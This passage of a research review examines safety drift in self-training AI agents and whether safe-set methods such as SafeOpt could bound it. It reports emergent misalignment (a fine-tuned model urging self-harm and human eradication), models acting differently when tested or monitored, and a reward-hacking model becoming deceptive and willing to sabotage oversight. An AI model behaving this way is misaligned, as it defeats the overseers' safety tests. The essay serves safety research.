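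The contrast between 44% and zero is an artefact of how the researchers chose the tests. They kept only tests that the fixed agent had passed in an initial trial, then had software rewrite the tasks, up to five times each, to find cases where the updated agent failed and the fixed one did not. This is a reasonable way to find out what can go wrong, but it can't measure how often an ordinary assistant would fail. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting cases may not be representative.

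A fairer comparison includes every version of a task that the search produced. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and the fixed agents failed 833, or 24%. In 514 cases only the updated agent failed, and in 242 only the fixed agent did. The eight-point difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it probably overstates the everyday effect, because the search was looking for cases where the updated agents did worse. The fixed agents, which did not update themselves, had about three quarters as many failures as the updated agents.

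In the selected tests, stored tools were the most dangerous kind of update, with a failure rate of 56%, compared with 39% for standing instructions and 37% for memory procedures. The model may notice a bad rule in memory before following it, but a stored tool runs without that check. One tool, for example, removed sensitive details only when the agent specifically asked it to.

### Evidence that safety training can last

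Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected to find the usual decline in safety but did not. He trained four open models first for safety and then for helpfulness, and tested them on tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests were legitimate, but an agent could do harm by acting hastily. One request was to increase a patient's medication, but it didn't specify the new dose. The safe response was to find out the dose or ask, but the untrained models often guessed.

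To measure how much safety survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Suppose a model scores 2.5 out of 3 for safety after safety training alone, and 1.5 after helpfulness training alone. If it scores 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, persistence is 84%. The four models averaged 84% persistence, and none fell below 64%. When helpfulness training came first, safety training erased nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

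Plaut acknowledges that he used one benchmark, one training method and four models far from the state of the art, and that he could not rule out that his helpfulness training was too weak to undo much. More importantly here, his models learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts by 27 models, in which somebody had already marked the better attempt of each pair, rather than from data they collected themselves. The result shows that later training need not destroy safety, but he did not test a loop in which each version of a model produces the data for the next.

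In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) examined a method closer to Absolute Zero's, although people chose the problems. They studied reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems whose answers software can check, and tested the resulting models on about 1,400 harmful prompts. Safety stayed the same or improved.

Their theory explains when this should happen. Training pays a reward for success but charges a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For any prompt, let g be the success rate of a particular way of responding, s its safety rate, and η the strength of the penalty. The ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each way of responding by w = exp(g/η), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The change in average safety is then

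change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's responses. If safe responses succeed as often as unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Suppose half of a model's responses to some prompt are cautious and safe, and the other half are hasty and unsafe. The cautious ones succeed 40% of the time and the hasty ones 60%. With η = 1, training lowers the share of cautious responses from 50% to 45%. With η = 0.1, which allows the model to move much further, training lowers it to 12%. The reward doesn't measure safety in either case, but training favors the hasty responses because they succeed more often.

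If a harmful request is unrelated to the training problems, no response to it earns a reward, so the formula predicts no change. The theory is least convincing here because it treats every prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, and training on narrow data can change its behaviour broadly. Liu and colleagues saw refusals fall after training on exercises unrelated to harmful requests.

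### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things and tested different kinds of safety:

| Study | What the system learned from | Drift measured in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, Absolute Zero | Exercises it wrote | Trained model | Less safe |
| Liu and colleagues | Exercises it wrote | Trained model | Fewer refusals |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | Its own stored experience | Actions | More harmful tasks carried out |
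| Das and colleagues | Its own updates to instructions, memory or tools | Actions | More failures |
| Plaut | Fixed recordings from 27 models | Trained model | 84% of safety gains kept |
| Cho and colleagues | Problems chosen by people | Trained model | Safety kept |

Safety fell in all four studies that used self-gathered data and held up in the two that did not. Self-gathered data may have caused the decline, but the studies also differ in their models, training methods and tests. Plaut measured whether agents handle legitimate requests with care, while Liu and colleagues measured whether models refuse harmful ones, and a model could easily get better at one and worse at the other. Researchers could settle the question by training two copies of one model in the same way, one on its own exercises and one on exercises written by people, and giving both the same safety tests.

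None of the six measured how far the collected data had moved from data that people had checked. This measurement matters for limiting drift early, because the data change before the model trained on them does.

### Systems retrained on live users

Training loops in the laboratory usually have a reliable way to check answers, such as software. A company that retrains a model on live conversations has to infer from users' behaviour whether an answer was good, and it can infer wrongly.

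*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a conversational model that its developers improved over successive public versions. They used reward models to predict which of two answers people would prefer. One reward model, trained on real users' conversations, rated version 12's answers higher more than 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference, but engagement fell in live use. The developers noticed the problem because a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, gave sharply different results, and because they tested each version against the previous one on live traffic.

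This is drift in a deployed system, but it concerns engagement rather than safety. Cursor's published live results for its coding model likewise measure how many edits users kept and how often they complained. Neither kind of figure would show that a model had become more willing to help with something harmful, and users who want such help might even count as satisfied.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which presents a way to learn from users' follow-up messages, warns that those messages may reward misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that some users could deliberately steer a model. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) simulated the cycle of use and retraining with a small model, training each generation on successful plans from earlier use. Within five generations, the model solved more than twice as many planning problems as at the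 start. Software could check whether those plans worked. The paper warns that when users' choices decide which records are kept for training, those choices act as a hidden reward that is hard to control and may conflict with safety training.

There are few direct measurements of safety across successive versions of a model retrained on data from live users. The companies that run such systems are best placed to take these measurements, since they already keep the old versions and test each new one before release.

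## What would a safe region mean for an AI system that learns from its own data?

AI systems can become less safe as they learn from data they gather themselves, so developers have good reason to want a rule that keeps such a system near what people have checked. But to use SafeOpt's rule, someone has to decide what counts as an input, how to measure the distance between two inputs, and which number has to stay above the threshold. These decisions were easy in the clinic, because Sui and colleagues could describe each stimulation pattern by four numbers and measure the muscle's response.

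One example is a coding agent that chooses its own practice tasks. In each round, it picks a batch of programming exercises, tries them in a sandbox and trains on the record of its attempts. Its developers have tested and approved one version, and they want later versions to be about as careful with other people's files and passwords.

### Choosing the input

The smallest candidate for the input x is a single command. The input can be text, because a GP needs only a kernel that gives the similarity of any two inputs. But two commands that differ by one character can have very different effects. For example, one might delete the project's temporary folder and the other the whole machine's. The effect also depends on the state, since deleting a folder does little harm if there is a backup. A safe set of commands would have to take the state into account, as SafeMDP does. It would also cover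 only the harm the agent does while practising, not what it learns.

If x is a prompt and f(x) is the safety of the agent's reply, the safe set contains the requests that one finished version of the agent answers safely. Knowing this set could help a company decide which requests to accept, but not which exercises the agent should train on.

To cover what the agent learns, x has to describe the training. A single practice task is too small a unit, because its effect may depend on the other tasks in the batch. Another option is the weight update, which is the change that training makes to the model's parameters. It is already a list of numbers, so distance is easy to define. And if x is the complete set of weights, f stays fixed, because the same weights under the same conditions always have the same average safety. But the list has billions of numbers, and in that many dimensions a certificate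 would cover practically nothing.

That leaves the batch, which is also what the agent actually chooses. Let f(x) be the safety of the agent after it has trained on batch x. The other ingredients then look like this:

| Ingredient | Spinal stimulation | Coding agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | Four numbers | A batch of exercises and attempts | It has no natural description in a few numbers |
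| Distance | Difference between the numbers | Similarity of the text, or of the model's internal activity | Similar batches can have different effects |
| Safety function f | Muscle response | Average safety after training on the batch | An average can hide a change in one behaviour |
| Seed set | Patterns known to be safe | Batches whose effect developers have tested | Harmless content may not have a harmless effect |
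| Measurement | Recorded muscle activity | Score on safety tests | The agent may recognize the tests |
| Threshold h | Lowest acceptable response | Lowest acceptable score | Rare, severe harms hardly change the score |

Das and colleagues give each task its own safety condition and score each attempt 1 if it meets the condition and 0 if it does not. Their safety function is the agent's average score over tasks and attempts, which turns a yes-or-no property into a number between 0 and 1 that a GP can model.

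A batch of exercises should count as a seed only after someone has trained a copy of the agent on it and tested the copy. SafeOpt requires f(x) ≥ h for each seed, which here means that the agent must still be safe after training on the batch. Developers can't establish this just by having people read and approve the exercises. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) language models on chemistry answers that people had written for a question-and-answer website. One version of the data used the answer with the most votes for each question, and the other used the one with the fewest. Both versions led to harmful answers on unrelated subjects, although the unpopular answers had a stronger effect.

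The coding agent is easier to test safely than a patient. A clinician can learn what a pattern does only by applying it to the patient, but developers can train a copy of the agent, test it in a sandbox and throw it away. If the sandbox contains the copy, an unsafe batch wastes only computing time. The risk comes when developers rely on those tests and release the copy or let it gather the next batch.

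### Similar data, different behaviour

A developer who chooses a kernel or a Lipschitz constant assumes that similar inputs are similarly safe. For training data, the main evidence against this assumption is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. On prompts unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity.

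In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and found it in many other subjects. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight areas of advice, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write three answers to each request: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every area, while training on correct answers did not. For example, when asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank.

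Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for any distance based on text, because a subtly wrong answer is probably closer to the correct answer than an absurd answer to the same question is.

Suppose the agent's safety score is 0.99 after training on a good batch and 0.72 after training on a bad one, and the threshold is 0.95. A drop this large is realistic. In the experiments of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 27.7% of a fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. If d is the distance between the two batches, L must be at least 0.27/d. The good batch scores 0.04 above the threshold, so its certificate extends at most 0.04/L, which is no more than about 15% of the way to the bad batch. This limit holds however distance is measured. If the measure places secure and insecure answers to the same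 requests close together, the certificate covers little more than near-copies of the good batch, and the safe region hardly grows.

The function f may still be smooth in some other description of the data, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* suggests one. Throughout fine-tuning, the experimenters removed from the model's internal activity a small set of directions they had linked to a misaligned persona. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they removed the same number of random directions, the share was 27.5%. Perhaps the useful distance between two batches is the difference in how far they would push the model along the persona directions, however similar the texts look.

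So far, such measures predict only part of the outcome. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning and used it to predict how safely the fine-tuned model would answer. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions. They can help decide what to test, but a certificate needs a limit on the error, which they don't provide.

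Other results make emergent misalignment look less universal. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen data sets known to cause it, and measured how much each model's behaviour deteriorated. On a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result, the models' averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size made no clear difference, and the two newest models changed least. However, the fine-tuning method adjusts only parts of a network, and the researchers suspect it had a limited effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of that model's unusual design. They also ran each combination of model and data set only once.

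The model in these experiments most like the coding agent is one that Wang and colleagues trained on real programming tasks, where it learned to obtain rewards by cheating. Its behavior also changed beyond the tasks it practiced on. It became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier papers claimed. They made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice and then trained it on safe advice. It seemed to recover after only 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice no longer had much effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Even so, their result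 doesn't make it easier to draw a safe region. If something as superficial as the length of an answer can decide how training turns out, the distance between batches has to account for length and for any other such property that nobody has thought of yet.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, so developers also cannot assume that mixing in good data will weaken the effect of bad data.

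### When the safety test is biased

SafeOpt's proof allows for noisy measurements as long as the errors average zero. A clinician who repeats a stimulation and averages the results gets closer to the true response. The score on an AI safety test may also contain an error that does not average out:

measured score = f(x) + b(x) + noise

The bias b(x) is the difference between the agent's average safety in the test and its average safety in real use. Suppose the agent acts safely in 90% of real tasks but in 97% of test tasks, and the threshold is 95%. After 100 test tasks, the lower confidence bound (two standard errors below the average) is about 93.6%, so the rule correctly rejects the batch. After 1,000 test tasks, the bound rises to 95.9%, and the rule certifies the batch. More testing makes the result worse because the interval narrows around the test average of 97% instead of the real-use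 average of 90%.

An agent that recognizes a test could produce such a bias. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news outlet's summary of the institute's December 2026 report. If an agent behaves more safely during the test than in real work, its score is too high and the region is too large. If it treats the test as a game and takes risks that it would avoid in real work, its score is too low, which only makes the region smaller than necessary.

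Developers often don't know which of these applies. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's published safety assessment of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. In 43% of the automated audit conversations, investigators who examined the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice it made. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. This rise would be a further problem for safe-set expansion. If training makes an agent better at recognizing tests, its score may improve while its real safety stays the same, and the algorithm would treat the improvement as grounds to expand the safe set.

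If developers knew an upper limit on the bias, they could subtract it from every score, as LoSBO subtracts the largest possible measurement error. In the example above, they would have to subtract seven percentage points, so even a score of 100% would guarantee only 93%, and no batch could pass.

A test with the wrong questions can also be biased, even if the agent is unaware of it. Wang and colleagues trained a model on about 200 harmless examples, which fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code on their general test questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarizes later work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that such training can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the original training data. For a coding agent, those prompts are requests for code, which make up most of its work.

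A single score can also miss a change. Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight questions and report the share of misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues compared this share with separate measurements of eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. Averaged over their models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on the eight questions, yet discrimination rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in at least one behaviour. Developers could address this problem by using the version of SafeOpt with several safety functions and giving each behaviour its own. They would still have to think of each behaviour in advance and trust the language models that usually grade the answers. Domingues and colleagues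 used two graders from different companies because results depend on the choice of grader and the cutoff it uses.

### Certificates that expire

A SafeOpt trial gives the learner information about f without changing f. Training on a batch also gives the developers information, but it changes the agent, so the next batch may have a different effect than it would have had a round earlier. Suppose developers certify a batch of exercises about speeding up slow programs because a copy of the approved agent stayed careful after training on it. Three rounds later, the agent has learned to value speed, and the same batch might now be enough to make it skip its safety checks. The original test was done correctly, but its result may not hold for the changed agent.

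SafeOpt cannot respond to this, because its confidence intervals can only shrink and a certified setting stays certified. In *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) developed TVSafeOpt, a version for safety functions that change over time. It needs one more number, Δₜ, which is the most that any setting's safety can change between rounds t and t + 1.

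TVSafeOpt makes three changes to the original algorithm:

1. The kernel depends on time as well as on the settings. Two measurements count as closely related only if both their settings and their dates are close, so old results gradually lose their influence.
2. Before the algorithm intersects an old confidence interval with a new one, it widens the old interval on both sides by the most the function could have changed since the last round.
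3. To certify a setting, it subtracts Δₜ as an additional safety margin.

The new safe set is

Sₜ = all x′ for which some x in Sₜ₋₁ has ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) − Δₜ ≥ h

This set can shrink. Suppose a setting's lower bound is 0.5 above the threshold, Δ is 0.1 in every round, and the GP and neighbouring settings give no help. After four rounds without a new measurement, the lower bound is only 0.1 above the threshold. The rule subtracts another 0.1, so the setting only just passes, and it fails one round later. Its certificate has expired although nobody has seen anything go wrong. The learner therefore has to use trials to keep old certificates valid as well as to find new settings, and the algorithm stops if every certificate expires.

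Li and colleagues prove that TVSafeOpt keeps every setting in its safe set safe with high probability, given valid limits on slope, norm and change. In a simple two-dimensional test, the starting point sometimes became unsafe. TVSafeOpt allowed for this, whereas SafeOpt kept treating the starting point as safe. They also simulated a gas-pumping station with three compressors that wore out at different rates while demand varied. TVSafeOpt had 73.9% fewer unsafe settings in its safe set than SafeOpt, but it covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and its total shortfall in performance was about 75% larger.

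This rule is only a partial answer for the coding agent. It rightly makes certificates lapse unless somebody renews them. But Δ would have to limit how much one round of training can change the agent's safety, and emergent misalignment gives reason to doubt that anyone knows such a limit. If developers choose a cautious value, such as half the range of the safety score, every certificate lapses after one round and the algorithm stops.

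Compressors also differ from the agent in why they change. They wear out whichever setting the operator tries next, so Li and colleagues can treat the amount of change as given. The agent changes because of the batch it has chosen, so a larger or stranger batch may cause a larger change. Developers could therefore limit how much each update can change the agent, which researchers have proposed as one substitute for a world model. Without such a limit, they can test each new version from scratch, but this only certifies the version tested and doesn't show which batch the agent can safely train on next.

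### Harms that give no warning

Safe-set expansion slows down near danger because the safety function falls as the learner approaches the threshold. An engineer tuning a cooling system can see the temperature rise from 70 to 80 degrees and stop before 90. Much of the harm a coding agent could do has no such intermediate stage. The agent either deletes a customer's database or doesn't, and one that came close to deleting it may leave the same record as one that never would.

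Averaging over many tasks, as Das and colleagues do, gives a graded score, but that score may not warn of rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that an agent deletes a database in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, developers would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure. Until the first failure, agents with failure rates of one in a million and one in 10,000 both have a perfect score. The learner therefore gets no signal that the risk is rising, and it keeps expanding the region it treats as safe.

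Rao and colleagues argue that alignment has no continuous, smooth and calibrated measure. Graders often give yes-or-no verdicts, scores on standard tests move in steps, and scores from toxic-language detectors do not correspond reliably to degrees of harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says its own assessment has a related limitation because relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

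However, f may be fairly smooth along a single training run, even if it isn't smooth from one batch to another. When Zhang and colleagues followed models through fine-tuning, misalignment mostly increased gradually as the models got better at predicting the training data. Developers who test often enough during a run could therefore stop early. Wang and colleagues identified an internal feature of GPT-4o that is linked to toxic characters. In some cases it revealed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before the model's answers did. A signal like this could serve as a warning, as the rising temperature does, but only for harms that it is known to precede. An agent that deletes a database because it misunderstood the request might not activate that feature.

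### Where the match is good

The comparison works much better if developers use SafeOpt to tune a few numbers rather than to choose data. Li and colleagues list applications of this kind, including controllers for four-legged robots, room heating, insulin doses and chemical plants. In each, somebody adjusts a few settings, similar settings usually have similar effects, and an instrument measures the result.

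A coding agent also has settings like these. Before training starts, developers might choose how many programs the agent may run at once in its sandbox and how much memory each may use. If these limits are too high, the programs can exhaust the host machine's memory and crash it. The safety function could be the memory left free at peak use, with a threshold somewhat above zero. Free memory falls gradually as the limits rise, and a meter records it whether or not the agent recognizes a test. The current, cautious limits can serve as the seed set. Because the agent's weights stay the same throughout, the certificates remain valid as long as the machine and the mix of tasks don't change.

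Developers could also tune training settings, such as the number of steps and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the approved version. To keep f fixed, they would start every trial from a copy of the same approved agent, train it with the chosen settings, test it and discard it. The agent could choose its own exercises during each trial, because the same starting point and settings lead to the same range of choices. Individual copies would still differ by chance, so developers would have to test the one they meant to release. The safety score would still depend on tests that the agent may recognize. Once developers adopt a trained copy as the new starting point, f changes and the old certificates no longer apply.

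## Can a neural network's uncertainty do the work of a Gaussian process?

A GP may not suit an AI system even where safe-set expansion does. Exact GPs are slow on large datasets and work less well on inputs with many dimensions, such as camera images. Neural networks can handle both. In their 2017 paper on Lyapunov functions, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a GP to analyse exploration but wrote that "for safety any suitable, well-calibrated model is applicable".

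"Well-calibrated" has a stricter meaning here than it usually has in machine learning. Let f(x, u) be the true next state after action u in state x, and let μₙ and σₙ be the model's prediction and uncertainty after n measurements. The model is well calibrated if there are multipliers βₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x, u) − μₙ(x, u)| ≤ βₙσₙ(x, u) for every n, every state x and every action u

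As in SafeOpt's proof, the probability covers all inputs and all times at once. β may change as data come in, but at any moment it has one value for all inputs, including states the machine has never visited and actions nobody has tried.

For a GP, the condition follows from a known bound on the RKHS norm, together with assumptions about the noise. Such a bound is hard to get, but the theorem at least states what we would need to know. Nobody has an equally clear statement for the neural networks engineers use in practice.

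Meeting the condition depends more on σ than on β, because no choice of β can fix a model whose uncertainty stays low where its errors are large. Suppose that at a familiar input a network's error is 0.05 and its σ is also 0.05, while at an unfamiliar input the error is 1 and σ is 0.02. Covering the error at the unfamiliar input takes β = 50. The interval at the familiar input then extends 2.5 in each direction, although the prediction there is off by only 0.05, and the learner can probably certify nothing.

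### Calibration on average

In the ordinary sense, a model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group the answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and always states 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

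A network's intervals can also have the right average coverage and still fail on a small group of inputs. Suppose its 95% intervals contain the true value for 950 of 1,000 test inputs, as they should. If 20 of the inputs are of an unfamiliar kind, all 20 may be among the 50 failures.

That may be acceptable if the mix of inputs stays the same in use. But a learner that expands a safe set goes to the edge of its data by design, and there it chooses inputs whose lower bounds pass the test. An untried input can pass because it is safe or because the network is overconfident about it, so the rule tends to select the inputs the network is most wrong about.

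### Ensembles and sampled models

The usual way to get an uncertainty estimate from neural networks is to train an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The average of their predictions serves as μ and the spread as σ. Training pushes the networks towards similar predictions near the data, but they extrapolate differently further away, so the spread usually grows.

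A GP can supply a similar group if the software draws several complete functions from it instead of computing an interval. Each function describes one way the world might respond, and a planner can try a policy against every one.

As with a GP, the planner uses the uncertainty pessimistically for safety, accepting a policy only if its expected cost stays within a budget d even under the worst plausible model. Among the accepted policies, it optimistically prefers one that could lead through very uncertain states.

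### Safe exploration with learned dynamics

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) extends SafeOpt's rule from single settings to whole policies. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

P(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any plausible model. D(π, π′) bounds how much higher the expected cost of π could be, given how far its actions differ from those of π′, so it plays the same role as L · d(x, x′) in SafeOpt. If the dynamics have a known norm bound and the learner starts with a safe policy, every episode is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. "Safe" here refers to the expected total cost of an episode.

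The rule is hard to compute for continuous states and actions, so the experiments use approximations. With a GP, ActSafe learned about a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart for ten episodes each without incurring any cost. A version that planned with the GP's mean alone was unsafe.

For simulated robots that steer by camera images, As and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural networks. They considered it impractical to ensure safety with a network that starts from random weights, so they did not count unsafe actions in the first 200,000 of five million steps. After that, the learner still broke the cost limit, but much less than competing methods did. The planner added λσ to the predicted cost of each step, where λ sets the degree of pessimism. A suitable λ would in theory make the estimate a true upper bound, but As and colleagues tuned λ like any other setting, much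 as SafeOpt's users have tuned β.

Wendl and colleagues add a fallback, called a prior policy, trained beforehand in a simulator or on recorded data. It must be cautious enough to be safe under every model plausible at the start. Before each action, the learner adds up the cost so far in the episode, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy, and a penalty for uncertainty along the way. If the total reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over.

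Suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 15, the predicted cost is 7 and the penalty is 4. The total is 26, which exceeds the budget, so the learner must fall back on the prior policy. If more data reduce the penalty to 2, the total drops to 24 and the same action is allowed. The actual rule also discounts later costs. When the learner practises inside its own model, the episode ends wherever the prior policy would have taken over, which encourages the learner to find good policies that don't need the fallback.

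Wendl and colleagues changed the dynamics of five simulated tasks after training the prior policy, and their method still kept within the cost limit throughout learning. It also did so in five training runs on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres to a goal, where its final reward was about twice the prior policy's. The safety theorem assumes a well-calibrated model, whereas the experiments used the spread of an ensemble to estimate uncertainty, which Wendl and colleagues found reliable in practice. These results are weaker evidence for the ensemble's reliability than they look, because a cautious fallback also contributes to the method's safety.

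*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* draws M functions from a GP and requires a policy to stay within the budget, with a margin, under every one of them. The proof needs at least one of these functions to lie within a distance ζ of the truth at every input. The margin then covers the remaining gap. A sufficient number of samples is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), where p = exp(−m(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))

Here m is the number of state variables, B is the norm limit, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. The number p is a lower limit on the chance that one random function comes close enough. With m = 2, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires more than 24,000 samples even if φ(ζ) is zero.

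The experiments used 30. The main experiments also sampled each step of a run separately, which is faster but which the theory doesn't cover. The method still broke no limits in five runs each on the pendulum and the cart, while planning with the mean prediction broke limits on both.

The neural version uses five networks, and the paper says it "does not inherit the GP theorems", since nothing guarantees that any of the five is close to the truth. The method still stayed within the limit in every episode on five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs of each task. After training on 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe policy, it also stayed within the limit on a real race car for 75 episodes in each of three runs, though the limit allowed light contact with the tyres.

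These good results make ensembles a reasonable choice for a machine that starts with plenty of relevant data. They don't establish the well-calibrated condition, because an experiment can test it only at the states the machine visits. Both As and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues mention methods for recalibrating a network after training, but those methods match the uncertainty to errors on data already collected, so they don't establish that it is calibrated for untried inputs.

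### When every member makes the same mistake

The members of an ensemble can agree because the data determine the answer, or because they all fill a gap in the data in the same way. The spread of their predictions does not distinguish between these cases.

Suppose a coding agent predicts what share of a project's tests will still pass after it deletes a folder. The prediction has two inputs, the folder's size x in gigabytes and a flag z, which is 1 if other programs share the folder and 0 if they don't. Each of five ensemble members has the form

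prediction = a + bx + cz

All the agent's records come from unshared folders, and nearly all the tests passed. The records determine a and b, but since z was always 0, they contain no information about c. Developers often add a small penalty on large weights during training, which pulls c towards zero in all five members.

The agent now considers deleting a 2-gigabyte shared folder. The members predict 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, so the mean is 0.98 and the standard deviation is about 0.006. With β = 3, the lower bound is about 0.96, which is above the threshold of 0.95, so the rule allows the deletion. Afterwards, only 40% of the tests pass.

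The error of 0.58 is about 92 standard deviations. A β of 92 would have covered it, but would also have ruled out unshared folders for which the members' predictions were equally close. Training fifty members instead of five would not help, because the penalty would pull c towards zero in all of them. Without the penalty, c would keep its random starting value in each member, because training on these records would not change it. The members' predictions for shared folders would then differ, but by an amount that depended on how the starting values were chosen, not on the danger.

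A GP can do better here. With a squared-exponential kernel that treats z as one more dimension with a length scale of 1, the standard deviation for a shared folder never falls below √(1 − e⁻¹), or about 80%, of its original value, however many unshared folders the agent deletes. The GP's uncertainty stays high because somebody chose a kernel that depends on the flag. If nobody had recorded the flag, the GP would have made the same wrong prediction as the ensemble, with as little uncertainty.

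### Confidence in language models

A coding agent's world model may well be a language model, which can predict the result of a command and give a confidence level for that prediction. Most studies of such confidence test whether it separates right answers from wrong ones, which is not quite the same as detecting unfamiliar inputs. Some also test the model on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on, and these come closest to what safe-set expansion requires.

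Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model often lacked information. Ordinary reinforcement learning pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their alternative also asks for a stated confidence q and pays

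reward = r − (q − r)²

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains both by choosing the likeliest answer and by stating its confidence honestly. With p = 0.6, an honest 60% earns 0.36 on average, and claiming certainty earns 0.20.

The table compares several sources of confidence on HotpotQA and six other question sets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

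| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Separate network that judges the answers | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Stated, after training with the new reward | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

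Ordinary training made stated confidence less accurate on the unfamiliar sets and no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The new reward did much better, and on HotpotQA it nearly removed the calibration error, reducing it to 0.03. But the error was seven times as large on the unfamiliar sets, where the separate network and the probe also did much worse. A learner that relied on the HotpotQA figure would be overconfident once it moved beyond familiar questions.

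In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning made a small open model, Qwen3-8B, more accurate but raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error on competition mathematics rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Rewarding calibration may not fully solve the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that training can reinforce only the confidence values a model outputs, which are mostly a few high ones. Training then shifts the model among these values until its average confidence is about right, but hard questions still get high confidence.

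Better calibration is possible when new cases resemble old ones. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) used conformal calibration, which sets the width of an uncertainty range from held-out cases. Ranges meant to cover 90% of new cases covered 94% and 90% of them. But the new cases had the same experimental design as the old ones, and a learner at the edge of its safe set can't assume that what it meets next will be similar to what it has already seen.

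Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a common measure of this, groups the answers by meaning and is low if most fall into one group. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked at errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples but only 0.36 to 0.54 for the repeated ones.

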